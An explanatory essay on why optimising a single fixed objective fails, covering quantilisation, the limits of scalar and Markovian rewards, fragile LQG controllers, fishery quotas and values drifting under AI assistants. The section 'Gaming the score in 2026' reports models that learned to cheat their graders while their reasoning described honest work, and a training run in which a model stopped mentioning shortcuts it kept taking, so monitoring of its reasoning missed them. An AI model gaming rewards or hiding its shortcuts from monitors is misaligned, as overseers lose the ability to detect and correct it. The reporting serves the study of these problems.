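Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed making the controller less selective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a program that maximises its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as a record of what human traders do. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

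Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. For a top fraction q, the factor is at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in a million human trades sets off a crash, at most one in 10,000 trades by a 1% quantiliser will, however profitable a crash would be. The KL penalty does not limit how much more likely an action can become in this way. In the heavy-tailed example, a divergence of 0.15 was enough to make the worst responses ten million times as likely.

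Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when the bound holds. If true performance is the proxy plus a hidden part that can only be harmful, and the hidden harm in human demonstrations averages at most k, then a quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large benefit. The demonstrations might then look harmless on average because a few brilliant actions make up for some terrible ones, and the top fraction q might contain only the terrible ones. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee in that case.

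The bound also covers only a single choice. A controller that picks from the top tenth at every step can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a particular run of six a million times as likely. Quantilising once over whole policies avoids this compounding, but it requires a base distribution of whole policies.

Like early stopping, drawing at random from the top tenth gives worse results when the protection isn't needed. If measurement errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true values, an option drawn this way from a thousand has an average true value of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring option.

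Early experiments gave quantilisation mixed support. Carey tried it on three simple simulated tasks where a maximiser games the score. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right, and the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Quantilisers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain imitation on two of them. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The only clear win over imitation came from a very selective quantiliser (q = 0.01) on a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forwards.

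### Gaming the score in 2026

Recent training runs show that models still find and exploit errors in how developers score them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained open models by reinforcement learning and saw consistent gaming of the reward across a range of models and settings. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that this work was done at the UK's AI Security Institute on programming-contest problems, with Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. These models are well behind the current frontier. With a KL penalty added, they still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

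In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a related problem, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, the text it produces before answering. The run did not feed into any production model, including Argon.

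During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

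The developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, and mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning were a good sign that it was taking them until training began to suppress those mentions. This is close to what Goodhart described, but the developers also lost a way of detecting shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone makes cheating easier to spot but does not remove the incentive to cheat, and Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

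## What a single number cannot express

Even if a designer has listed every attribute that matters and can measure each one perfectly, the controller still needs a rule for choosing between outcomes that are better in one respect and worse in another. Designers usually use a weighted sum, but for some goals no set of weights gives the right choice. Researchers disagree about how many real goals are like this, and about whether a different kind of single score could express them.

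### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise a single reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about the hiding places. The program AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, and from that it learned openings, tactics and how to play safe when ahead. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since even a machine that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might end up studying the tides, persuading people to help and founding a pebble-collecting company.

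"Reward is enough" makes a claim about which abilities a reward can produce. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote it, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. The pebble machine would support the claim about abilities but not the reward hypothesis, since hardly anyone wants that many pebbles. The reward hypothesis is the claim that matters for control. Silver and colleagues keep the two apart, but they do write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

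Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations of objectives cannot reach some good solutions, and that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priorities. They also argue that scalar problems are a special case of problems with several objectives, not the reverse, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A controller that has received only a total has no basis for adjusting when people's priorities change.

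Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker, because it is evidence against fixed weights rather than against a single objective. The value that an animal's brain assigns to food rises with hunger, and the value of drink rises with thirst. They take this as a sign that animals do not pursue a single objective, but a single score can give food more weight when the animal is hungry.

### A choice that no weights can make

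Imagine a controller that divides a reservoir's water between two villages during a drought. Each week it can send 10 units of water to the upper village or 10 to the lower one. It can also open both channels, but then some water leaks away and each village gets only 4.

With a weight of w on the upper village and 1 − w on the lower, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and, for the split, 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the first two options always scores at least 5 and the split never scores highest. Yet the split is Pareto-optimal, and it is the best choice for anyone who wants to protect whichever village is worse off. It would score highest at equal weights if it delivered more than 5 units to each village. Because it delivers only 4, it lies below the line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the Pareto front. Weighted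 sums cannot select options in such regions.

The controller could also toss a coin each week and send all the water to the winner. Each village would then receive 5 units on average, which is more than the split gives it.

| Plan | Average supply, upper and lower | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Smaller of the two averages | Average supply of the drier village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the upper village | 10 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
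| All to the lower village | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the villages have tanks and the drought lasts for months, the coin toss is better than the split, and the objection to weighted sums is much weaker. If a week without water is a disaster, good averages don't help, because one village runs dry every week. The argument for the split therefore holds only if every run has to be acceptable. Even when only averages matter, though, equal weights give the coin toss the same score as always sending all the water to the upper village, so maximising the sum does not favour the toss.

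The last column of the table is also a single number, and choosing by it gives the split. So a single number can express concern for the worse-off village in a given week. The difficulty arises when a controller receives its score in parts over time.

### Rewards that add up

A reinforcement learner maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* that gives later rewards less weight. In the standard set-up the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

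Now suppose the villages have tanks and the drought lasts two weeks. The best plan is to supply one village each week, in either order, which gives each village 10 units, compared with 8 if the water is split both weeks. If supplying the upper village earns a reward of a and supplying the lower one earns b, regardless of what happened the week before, then alternating earns a + b, ignoring discounting. For alternating to be the best plan, a + b must be larger than both 2a, the reward for supplying the upper village twice, and 2b, the reward for supplying the lower village twice. The first condition requires b to be larger than a and the second requires a to be larger than b, so no pair of rewards can satisfy both.

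In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank all possible policies using only the expected total each policy earns on each of several rewards. They prove that a scalar Markovian reward can produce the same ranking as such a rule only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it.

The proof represents policies as points, as Karwowski and colleagues did for Goodhart's law. The expected total of any Markovian reward is a linear function of a policy's point. If the ranking depends only on the expected totals of the original rewards, two policies with the same totals must tie, so the new reward must also give them the same expected total. The new reward's expected total is therefore a linear function that stays constant whenever the original totals do, which means it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect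 the ranking.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. If the preferences of a group and its members all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version needed its own proof because a controller can have infinitely many possible histories and can bring about only some of the probability distributions over them.

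### Priorities, worst cases and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules that a designer might reasonably want. Under *lexicographic priority*, the controller ranks policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. No Markovian reward can express this unless the lower-ranked rewards are trivial, or repeat or reverse the first. A reward that never contradicts the top priority must rank policies exactly as the top priority does, so it cannot break ties.

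A large weight on safety comes close to giving it strict priority. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and revenue a weight of 1, the controller gives up 0.001 units of safety for anything more than one unit of revenue. With a weight of a million, it would still make that trade for more than 1,000 units of revenue. If the controller were choosing from a finite list of policies, a large enough weight would reproduce the priority exactly, because any two policies that differed in safety would differ by at least some minimum amount. But Skalse and Abate also allow policies that act at random, and adjusting the probabilities can make the difference in safety arbitrarily small. In practice a large weight may be good enough, provided the designer knows roughly how much the less important rewards can vary.

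The worst-case rule ranks each policy by the lowest of its expected totals, as in the fourth column of the table above. It reduces to a single reward only when one of the rewards is always the lowest, so that the others never matter. Another rule counts how many rewards reach a set threshold. A single reward cannot express this rule once some policies reach a threshold and others miss it, because a weighted sum still increases with progress that the rule ignores. The fourth rule maximises one reward subject to a constraint on another. A single reward can express it only in cases such as when every policy meets the constraint or none does. Developers can train controllers to follow several of these rules, but with methods that keep the rewards separate or enforce the limits directly.

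Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists model this aversion to risk with a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows, such as the logarithm. Another theorem, proved by Skalse and Abate, shows that if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable history the same way, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5, which it nearly always is. A designer therefore cannot make a controller risk-averse by finding a second reward whose total is, say, the logarithm of the first reward's total. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the controller has already won, and a Markovian reward does not depend on past winnings.

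The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in a particular environment. If only one path leads to each state, as in a branching tree, the current state already records everything that has happened, so the designer can reshape the total freely.

### Being able to go back

People also give instructions about what must remain possible. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example that a controller should always be *able* to return to where it started, even if it never does. An ordinary reward depends on the states the controller visits and the actions it takes there, which don't show whether a way back exists.

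For any one known environment, the designer can avoid this problem by listing every state from which there is no return and penalising entry to it. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any modal task, some ordinary reward works in a given environment, but no single ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider the workaround unsatisfactory because people use reinforcement learning largely for environments they do not know in detail. This objection is fair for a robot exploring a collapsed building, but weaker for one in a warehouse whose owner has the floor plan.

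They sketch a remedy in which the controller also learns to estimate how well it could get back to the start from each state. The main reward falls to zero wherever that estimate is zero. They did not build or test the method. If it works, it could make a controller more robust to mistakes in its training. A robot that avoids places where it could fall has more margin for error than one that avoids only falling, especially if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

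### When one good policy is enough

Skalse and Abate acknowledge an important limit to these results. If the designer wants one particular policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. The reward is 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. For example, a reward given only for opening both channels will produce the split between the villages.

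Rewarding the right action in every state can make the desired policy optimal. But training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This method also requires the designer to know the right action in every state already, and a designer who knows that could program the policy directly. Scores are useful because they let people describe a good result without knowing how to achieve it.

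Some goals cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward, even if the reward only has to identify the best policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid on which the controller must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No Markovian reward makes these four policies better than all the rest. If going north is optimal from every square, and so is going east, then a policy that goes north from some squares and east from others is also optimal. Nor can a Markovian reward make playing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes each of the three moves optimal.

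Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes a small, fully described environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. This suggests that the failures are not confined to contrived cases, but people do not pick their goals at random, so the proportions are weak evidence about practical tasks.

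### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, each of which assigns probabilities to possible histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. |
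| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third prospect does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same step to the start of two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. |

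The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that whole histories can be scored so that the average score ranks prospects correctly. The reward for a step is then the amount by which it raises the score, and that amount may depend on everything that came before. The fifth axiom removes that dependence, so the reward can be Markovian. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

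Completeness fails if some values cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues give the example of justice and mercy, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, add a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. If a judge found a just sentence and a merciful one exactly equal, a very slight improvement to either would decide between them, but often such an improvement would leave the judge still unable to choose.

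A strict priority breaks continuity. Suppose a factory manager ranks a year of high output without a death above a year of ordinary output without a death, and both above any year with a death. Continuity requires some gamble between the best year and the worst to be exactly as good as the ordinary one. A manager who refuses any added risk of death for more output will reject every such gamble. Many people describe their values this way, but few live by them, since most accept a tiny risk of killing someone when they drive to the shops for a small convenience. So strict priorities may be less common in people's true objectives than in their stated ones.

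The villages with tanks violate temporal indifference if the aim is to maximize the smaller total supply. Before any water has flowed, supplying only the upper village and supplying only the lower one are equally good, so the difference in value is zero. After a week in which the upper village got the water, supplying the lower one is clearly better. Temporal indifference fails because multiplying zero by any factor cannot produce this positive difference.

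Preferring the coin toss for its averages breaks independence instead. Under this rule, sending everything to the upper village is as good as sending everything to the lower one. Independence requires the two options to stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with "everything to the upper village". But the first mixture still leaves the lower village dry, while the second is the coin toss, which the rule prefers. Bowling and colleagues show with an example of their own that a limit on an average also breaks independence. If a plant's average emissions must not exceed 10, a plan with output 5 and emissions of 10 beats one with output 8 and emissions of 12, which is over the limit. But if the plant shuts down completely on a random half of days, both plans are within the limit and the second is better.

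### Conflicts between ethical principles

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) gives a different argument against completeness. Philosophers who study population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people in them, have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain attractive principles all at once. The simplest theorem Eckersley uses is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

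Take a million people who all have a welfare of 100, where anything above zero is a life worth living.

1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add a very large number of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If the added group is large enough, a principle of aversion to inequality makes this at least as good.
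3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because everyone gains equally.
4. By a principle that puts quality first, some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose the original million are such a population. Then they are at least as good as the vast population at 3.

The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original, but the fourth implies that it is not. Any objective function that ranks all these outcomes must violate at least one of the principles. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, and neither does keeping several scores if a formula then combines them into one.

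One response is to give up a principle, as some philosophers do when they accept that a large enough population with barely worthwhile lives is better than a small, flourishing one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much, and proposes leaving some comparisons open. He proves that at least two of the four must stay open, because if the controller accepts the first three, transitivity settles the fourth.

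A controller still has to do something when it cannot rank two outcomes. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. He also considers a controller that is only partly sure which outcome is better, for example 70% sure. This uncertainty helps only if the controller treats it as a reason to hold back. If it maximises a probability-weighted average of scores, as in Russell's example of an uncertain machine, it is using a complete ranking again and has to violate one of the principles.

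These theorems concern decisions that affect who will exist, and a social feed or a factory controller rarely makes such decisions. Eckersley argues that the same tensions already arise on a small scale, for example when a system that allocates medical care weighs length of life against quality of life and fertility. He expects similar theorems for conflicts among freedom, knowledge and fairness. Researchers have proved some about fairness, but the case is much less developed there than for population size.

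### How much of the past the score may use

Much of the disagreement over scalar reward is about whether the reward may depend on the whole history. Silver and colleagues allow this in their formal model, where the environment produces each new observation, including the reward, from everything that has happened so far. Skalse and Abate rule it out. Both can therefore be right about risk, since a scalar reward can represent caution if it takes account of past winnings but generally cannot otherwise.

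Recording a little history often helps a great deal. For the villages with tanks, the controller needs only the two running totals. If the reward each week is the increase in the smaller total, alternating earns 0 and then 10, splitting twice earns 4 and 4, and supplying one village twice earns nothing. On the grid, a record of the first direction is enough. When a language model writes a response, its state normally includes all the text so far, so a reward model that scores the finished response can penalise a risky gamble or a broken promise anywhere in it. The reward model has no record of the language model's other conversations, so it cannot directly reward treating users evenly across them.

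A reward that depends on past events requires someone to know which events to record. Recording everything is safe in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn well from a reward that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add that a controller with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and so may an outside observer.

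Even with a longer record, a single number cannot express some goals. A robot that walks through a door and never tries to go back may produce the same record whether or not the door locked behind it. And if people value the coin toss itself, a record of where the water went doesn't show whether the upper village won a toss or got the water without one. The designer could add the toss to the record and score it, but with enough such additions the reward hypothesis becomes true of anything. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) points out that any behaviour maximises a function that is 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Nobody can use that function to choose an action, because they would have to know the outcome first.

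## What happens when the system is disturbed, changes or reacts

Even if an objective leaves nothing out, measures everything accurately and expresses what people want in one number, the controller has to predict what its actions will do. To do that, it needs a model of, for example, how fast a room warms up or how fast fish breed. The model may be slightly wrong from the start, it may go out of date, or people may change their behaviour in response to the controller.

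### Optimal and fragile

By the 1970s, control engineers could calculate the best controller for a large class of problems called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). In these problems, doubling an input doubles its effect, random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the objective is to minimize the expected sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Within the controller, an estimator called the Kalman filter combines noisy measurements with the model's predictions to estimate the system's state. A feedback rule then multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to get the action. If the model is right, no other controller achieves a lower expected sum.

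Engineers also want a *stability margin*, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before errors start to grow instead of shrinking. When sensors report the whole state exactly, the controller needs no estimator, and the optimal design has a large margin. It stays stable as long as the *gain*, meaning how strongly the system responds to the controls, is more than half the assumed value. Engineers did not know whether LQG controllers, which rely on an estimator, had a similar guarantee until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that they have none.

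Doyle's example has two state variables that both grow if left alone. The controller measures one, with some noise, and acts on the other. The designer sets two weights: q, for errors relative to control effort, and σ, for the assumed strength of disturbances relative to measurement noise. The optimal feedback rule and estimator then have strengths of

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If the real gain is m times the assumed one, the system can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

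d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With both weights at 60, f and d are each 10, so df is 100. The first condition then requires m to be above 0.92, and the second requires it to be below 1.01. If the real gain is more than 8% below the assumed one, or more than 1% above it, errors grow without limit and the quantity the controller was designed to minimize becomes infinite.

The margin shrinks as the weights rise, because df multiplies any error in the gain. With both weights at 9,600, a gain 0.01% too high makes the system unstable. Even with both weights close to zero, this system becomes unstable if the gain is more than 6.25% too high.

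Doyle and other engineers later developed *robust control*, which restores the margin by changing what the controller optimises. The designer minimises the worst-case cost over a range of systems, rather than the average cost in one assumed system. The range might include every system whose gain is within 20% of the assumed value. A controller that is unstable anywhere in that range has an infinite worst-case cost, so the optimiser rejects it. Worst-case cost is also a single objective fixed in advance, so Doyle's result is an argument against one popular objective and only a weak argument against single fixed objectives in general. Robust control usually gives up some average performance, and it guarantees nothing outside the range the designer chose.

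Doyle suggested an easier remedy, which is to make the controller safer by deliberately designing the estimator for disturbances that don't exist. In the two-state example with q = 1, suppose the designer gives the optimiser a false noise model in which enormous disturbances enter only through the control input. The system then stays stable at any gain from about half to more than 150 times the assumed value.

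Methods descended from LQG are now common in industry, and engineers rarely report margins as thin as those in Doyle's example. That may be because they choose moderate weights and test their designs, as Doyle said they would have to.

### A quota and a bad year

Doyle's controller fails because of a small error in its model. A fishery can fail even when the model is exactly right, if the controller takes the same action whatever happens. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture for economics students, uses a standard model in which a stock of x tonnes grows each year by

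r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here r is the growth rate and K is the capacity, the largest stock the water can support. Growth is low when the stock is small, because few fish can breed, and when it is large, because food is short. With r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, growth peaks at 125 tonnes a year when the stock is 500 tonnes. This peak is the *maximum sustainable yield* (MSY), the largest catch the fishery can support year after year.

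An agency that wants the largest lasting catch could set a fixed quota of 125 tonnes or let boats take a quarter of the stock each year. At a stock of 500 tonnes, both policies allow the same catch. If a cold winter reduces the stock to 450 tonnes, growth falls to 123.75 tonnes, slightly less than the fixed quota. Under that quota, the stock shrinks again and grows even less the next year.

| Years after the fall | Stock with a quota of 125 | Stock with a quarter caught |
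|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 434 | 497 |
| 20 | 403 | 500 |
| 30 | 322 | 500 |
| 38 | 20 | 500 |

In the 39th year there are too few fish left to fill the quota. The stock shrinks by less than 4% in the first ten years, which a survey at sea could easily miss. Under the other policy, boats catch 112.5 tonnes in the first year, which is less than the stock grows, so the stock recovers. The lost catch over the whole recovery totals about 53 tonnes, less than half of one year's quota.

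Real fisheries have good and bad years. QuantEcon simulated 2,000 fisheries under each policy for 100 years, with moderate random variation in growth. Under the quota, 68.5% of the fisheries collapsed, while none did under the proportional rule.

Lasting changes in the environment are a harder test. The next table gives the long-run annual catch if conditions change and the agency does not respond.

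| Growth rate and capacity | Largest possible catch | Quota of 125 | A quarter of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1,000 | 125 | 125, until a bad year | 125 |
| 0.5 and 800 | 100 | Collapse | 100 |
| 0.4 and 1,000 | 100 | Collapse | 94 |
| 0.3 and 1,000 | 75 | Collapse | 42 |
| 0.25 and 1,000 | 62.5 | Collapse | 0 |

If the growth rate drops to 0.4, the quota fails even without a shock, because the stock can grow by at most 100 tonnes a year, which is less than the quota. Starting from 500 tonnes, the fish are gone in the 12th year. Catching a quarter of the stock still yields 94 of a possible 100 tonnes a year. If only the capacity changes, this proportional rule is still exactly optimal, because the best fraction to catch is half the growth rate, whatever the capacity.

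The agency has the same objective under both policies, so feedback alone repairs most of the damage here. Even in the last two rows, the agency could recover the full yield by lowering the fraction to half the new growth rate, which would change its policy but not its objective. But the change in growth rate is hard to notice, because a stock shrinking towards a new equilibrium can look like one having a run of bad years.

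Feedback also depends on accurate measurement. If managers think there are twice as many fish as there are and set the catch from that estimate, boats take half the fish instead of the intended quarter. At a growth rate of 0.5, this eventually empties the fishery. Limiting the number of days that boats may fish avoids the need for an estimate, because a day's fishing brings in less when fish are scarce. But the limit has to tighten as fleets get better equipment.

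### Maximum sustainable yield in practice

Maximum sustainable yield became a policy goal before there was a theory to support it. Oreskes and Finley (2007), in *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish*, date its adoption in American fisheries policy to 1949 and in international policy to a conference in 1955. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, trace its first version to a bell-shaped curve that W. M. Chapman published in a State Department magazine in 1949, with no theory behind its shape. The curve suited American interests. Its left side represented stocks that were fished too little, such as the Latin American tuna that the US fleet wanted to catch, and its right side represented stocks that were fished too much, such as the Alaskan salmon that Japan wanted.

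Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that the State Department used the concept as a tool of foreign policy during the Cold War. The department worried that countries that could restrict fishing in their waters might then restrict passage through them. In 1954 Milner Schaefer gave the concept a proper model, the one used in the example above. By 1982 maximum sustained yield was a goal in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

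Two of the best-known collapses followed. The Peruvian anchovy fishery was the largest in the world in the early 1970s. Its managers relied on calculations that left out El Niño, the periodic warming that disrupts the currents the anchovy need. When a strong El Niño arrived in 1972, the heavily fished stock collapsed. Off Newfoundland, managers overestimated the number of cod and left too little margin for error. By the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had fallen by more than 90%. Neither case isolates the effect of the objective, because the managers in both also had bad information.

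Pauly and Froese defend the concept but think agencies should treat it as a limit instead of a target. If an agency aims for the stock size that gives the highest yield, and achieves it on average, the stock will be below that size about half the time, which is dangerous under a fixed quota. They recommend keeping stocks at around 60% of capacity. In the example, that means a quota of 120 tonnes and a stock of 600, which can recover from any fall that leaves more than 400. Giving up 4% of the catch lets the fishery survive the loss of almost a third of its fish. This is worthwhile, but an agency that does it is no longer maximising the catch, so Pauly and Froese concede a good deal to the critics.

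Pauly and Froese also accept that conditions are changing. They think growth rates have probably changed little but the carrying capacity for many species has changed radically, partly because the oceans are warming and fishing has removed predators. If that is right, catching a fixed share of the stock should work better than catching a fixed tonnage.

Some fisheries have recovered under management based on maximum sustainable yield. Lingcod off the US Pacific coast had fallen to 27% of the target stock by 1993. After managers cut catches sharply, the stock passed the target by 2004, though an unusually good breeding year in 1999 helped. *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the US fisheries agency now lists 15 of its 522 stocks as subject to overfishing, down from 23. Globally, however, the share of stocks fished sustainably fell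 from 64.5% to 62.4% in two years, according to UN figures reported by the seafood certifier MSC (2026). The UN also changed its method and added stocks, which may explain part of the fall.

### When control makes the system fragile

In the fishery, the action stays fixed while the environment changes for unrelated reasons. The ecologist C. S. Holling studied cases where successful control itself makes the system fragile. His *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience* (1981) compares fire control with efforts to protect balsam trees from budworm, an insect that eats their needles. Both worked in the short term but left forests open to larger and more costly outbreaks than any before.

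Small forest fires burn off dead wood and undergrowth. If a forest gains one unit of fuel a year and burns every ten years, each fire has ten units to burn. If a fire service puts out every fire for 60 years, its record of acres burnt looks excellent throughout, but the first fire to escape has 60 units to burn.

Holling and Meffe generalised this in their 1996 paper, *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. They argue that reducing a system's natural variation makes it less resilient to shocks. Early success also tends to lead the agency in charge to cut research and monitoring and concentrate on efficiency, while industries come to depend on the steady supply. The agency then lacks the information to notice the growing danger and has little freedom to respond to it. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the kinds and ranges of natural variation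 that keep a system resilient.

This is a serious warning, but the evidence for it consists mainly of examples, and many systems can be kept steady without harm. A thermostat that keeps a house at 68 degrees does not make the house fragile. The argument applies where variation has a useful effect that nobody takes into account, as when small fires clear fuel. The Golden Rule is hard to apply in advance because managers have to know which variation is critical.

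Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, found that even the founding works state the theory informally and somewhat inconsistently. Cox broke the theory into causal steps that researchers could test, and warned against reading it as a condemnation of all central control. The lingcod recovery supports that warning, since it began with managers ordering large cuts in the catch.

The theory also does not rule out a single fixed objective. A fire service that tried to minimise total damage over a century, with an accurate model of how fuel builds up, would let many small fires burn. Problems arise when the service counts only this year's fires or uses a model that omits the fuel. Holling and Meffe would probably answer that managers seldom understand a forest well enough to do better. This is the reasoning behind adaptive management, in which managers treat their policies as experiments.

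### Values that drift

People's values also change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how values change when everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values and also influences them.

The model represents values as points in a space. V is the user's current values and M is the assistant's picture of them. E is the set of values that works best in present social conditions, and it moves at speed v. At every step three things happen:

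- The user learns from experience and moves a fraction w of the way towards E.
- The assistant's influence pulls the user a fraction α of the way towards M.
- The assistant updates its picture, moving M a fraction λ of the way towards V.

Because M is always based on the user's past, the assistant's influence pulls backwards. If E moves steadily in one direction, all three points end up moving at speed v with constant gaps between them. The gaps follow from two equations:

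1. The assistant moves by λ(V − M) at each step, and this must equal v. So it trails the user by V − M = v/λ.
2. The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Substituting the first result gives w(E − V) = v + αv/λ.

Dividing by w gives the user's lag:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The table evaluates this at the paper's default values, v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column uses the paper's measure of how well the user's values suit current conditions, which is 1 for a perfect match.

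| Influence of the assistant (α) | User's lag | Steps behind | Fit with present conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.891 |

An assistant with a strong influence makes the lag six times as long, but under slow, steady drift the loss of fit is modest. The user is also unlikely to notice it, because the gap between user and assistant is v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the influence is. People in the model decide whether to use the assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

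A fixed objective corresponds to an assistant that never updates its picture, so λ is zero and M stays where it started. The user's speed then settles at wv/(α + w). With α = 0.1, this is (0.05/0.15)v, or one third of the speed v at which conditions drift, so the gap between the user and conditions grows for ever. After 1,000 steps, conditions have moved 2 units and the user about 0.66. In this model, regular updating therefore matters more than weak influence.

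Sudden changes are more damaging than slow drift. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, abruptly moved the optimum by 0.8 units, and measured how long average fit took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistant's influence was stronger, and slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Faster updating removed much of the delay. In a run with a larger shock of 1.5 units, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

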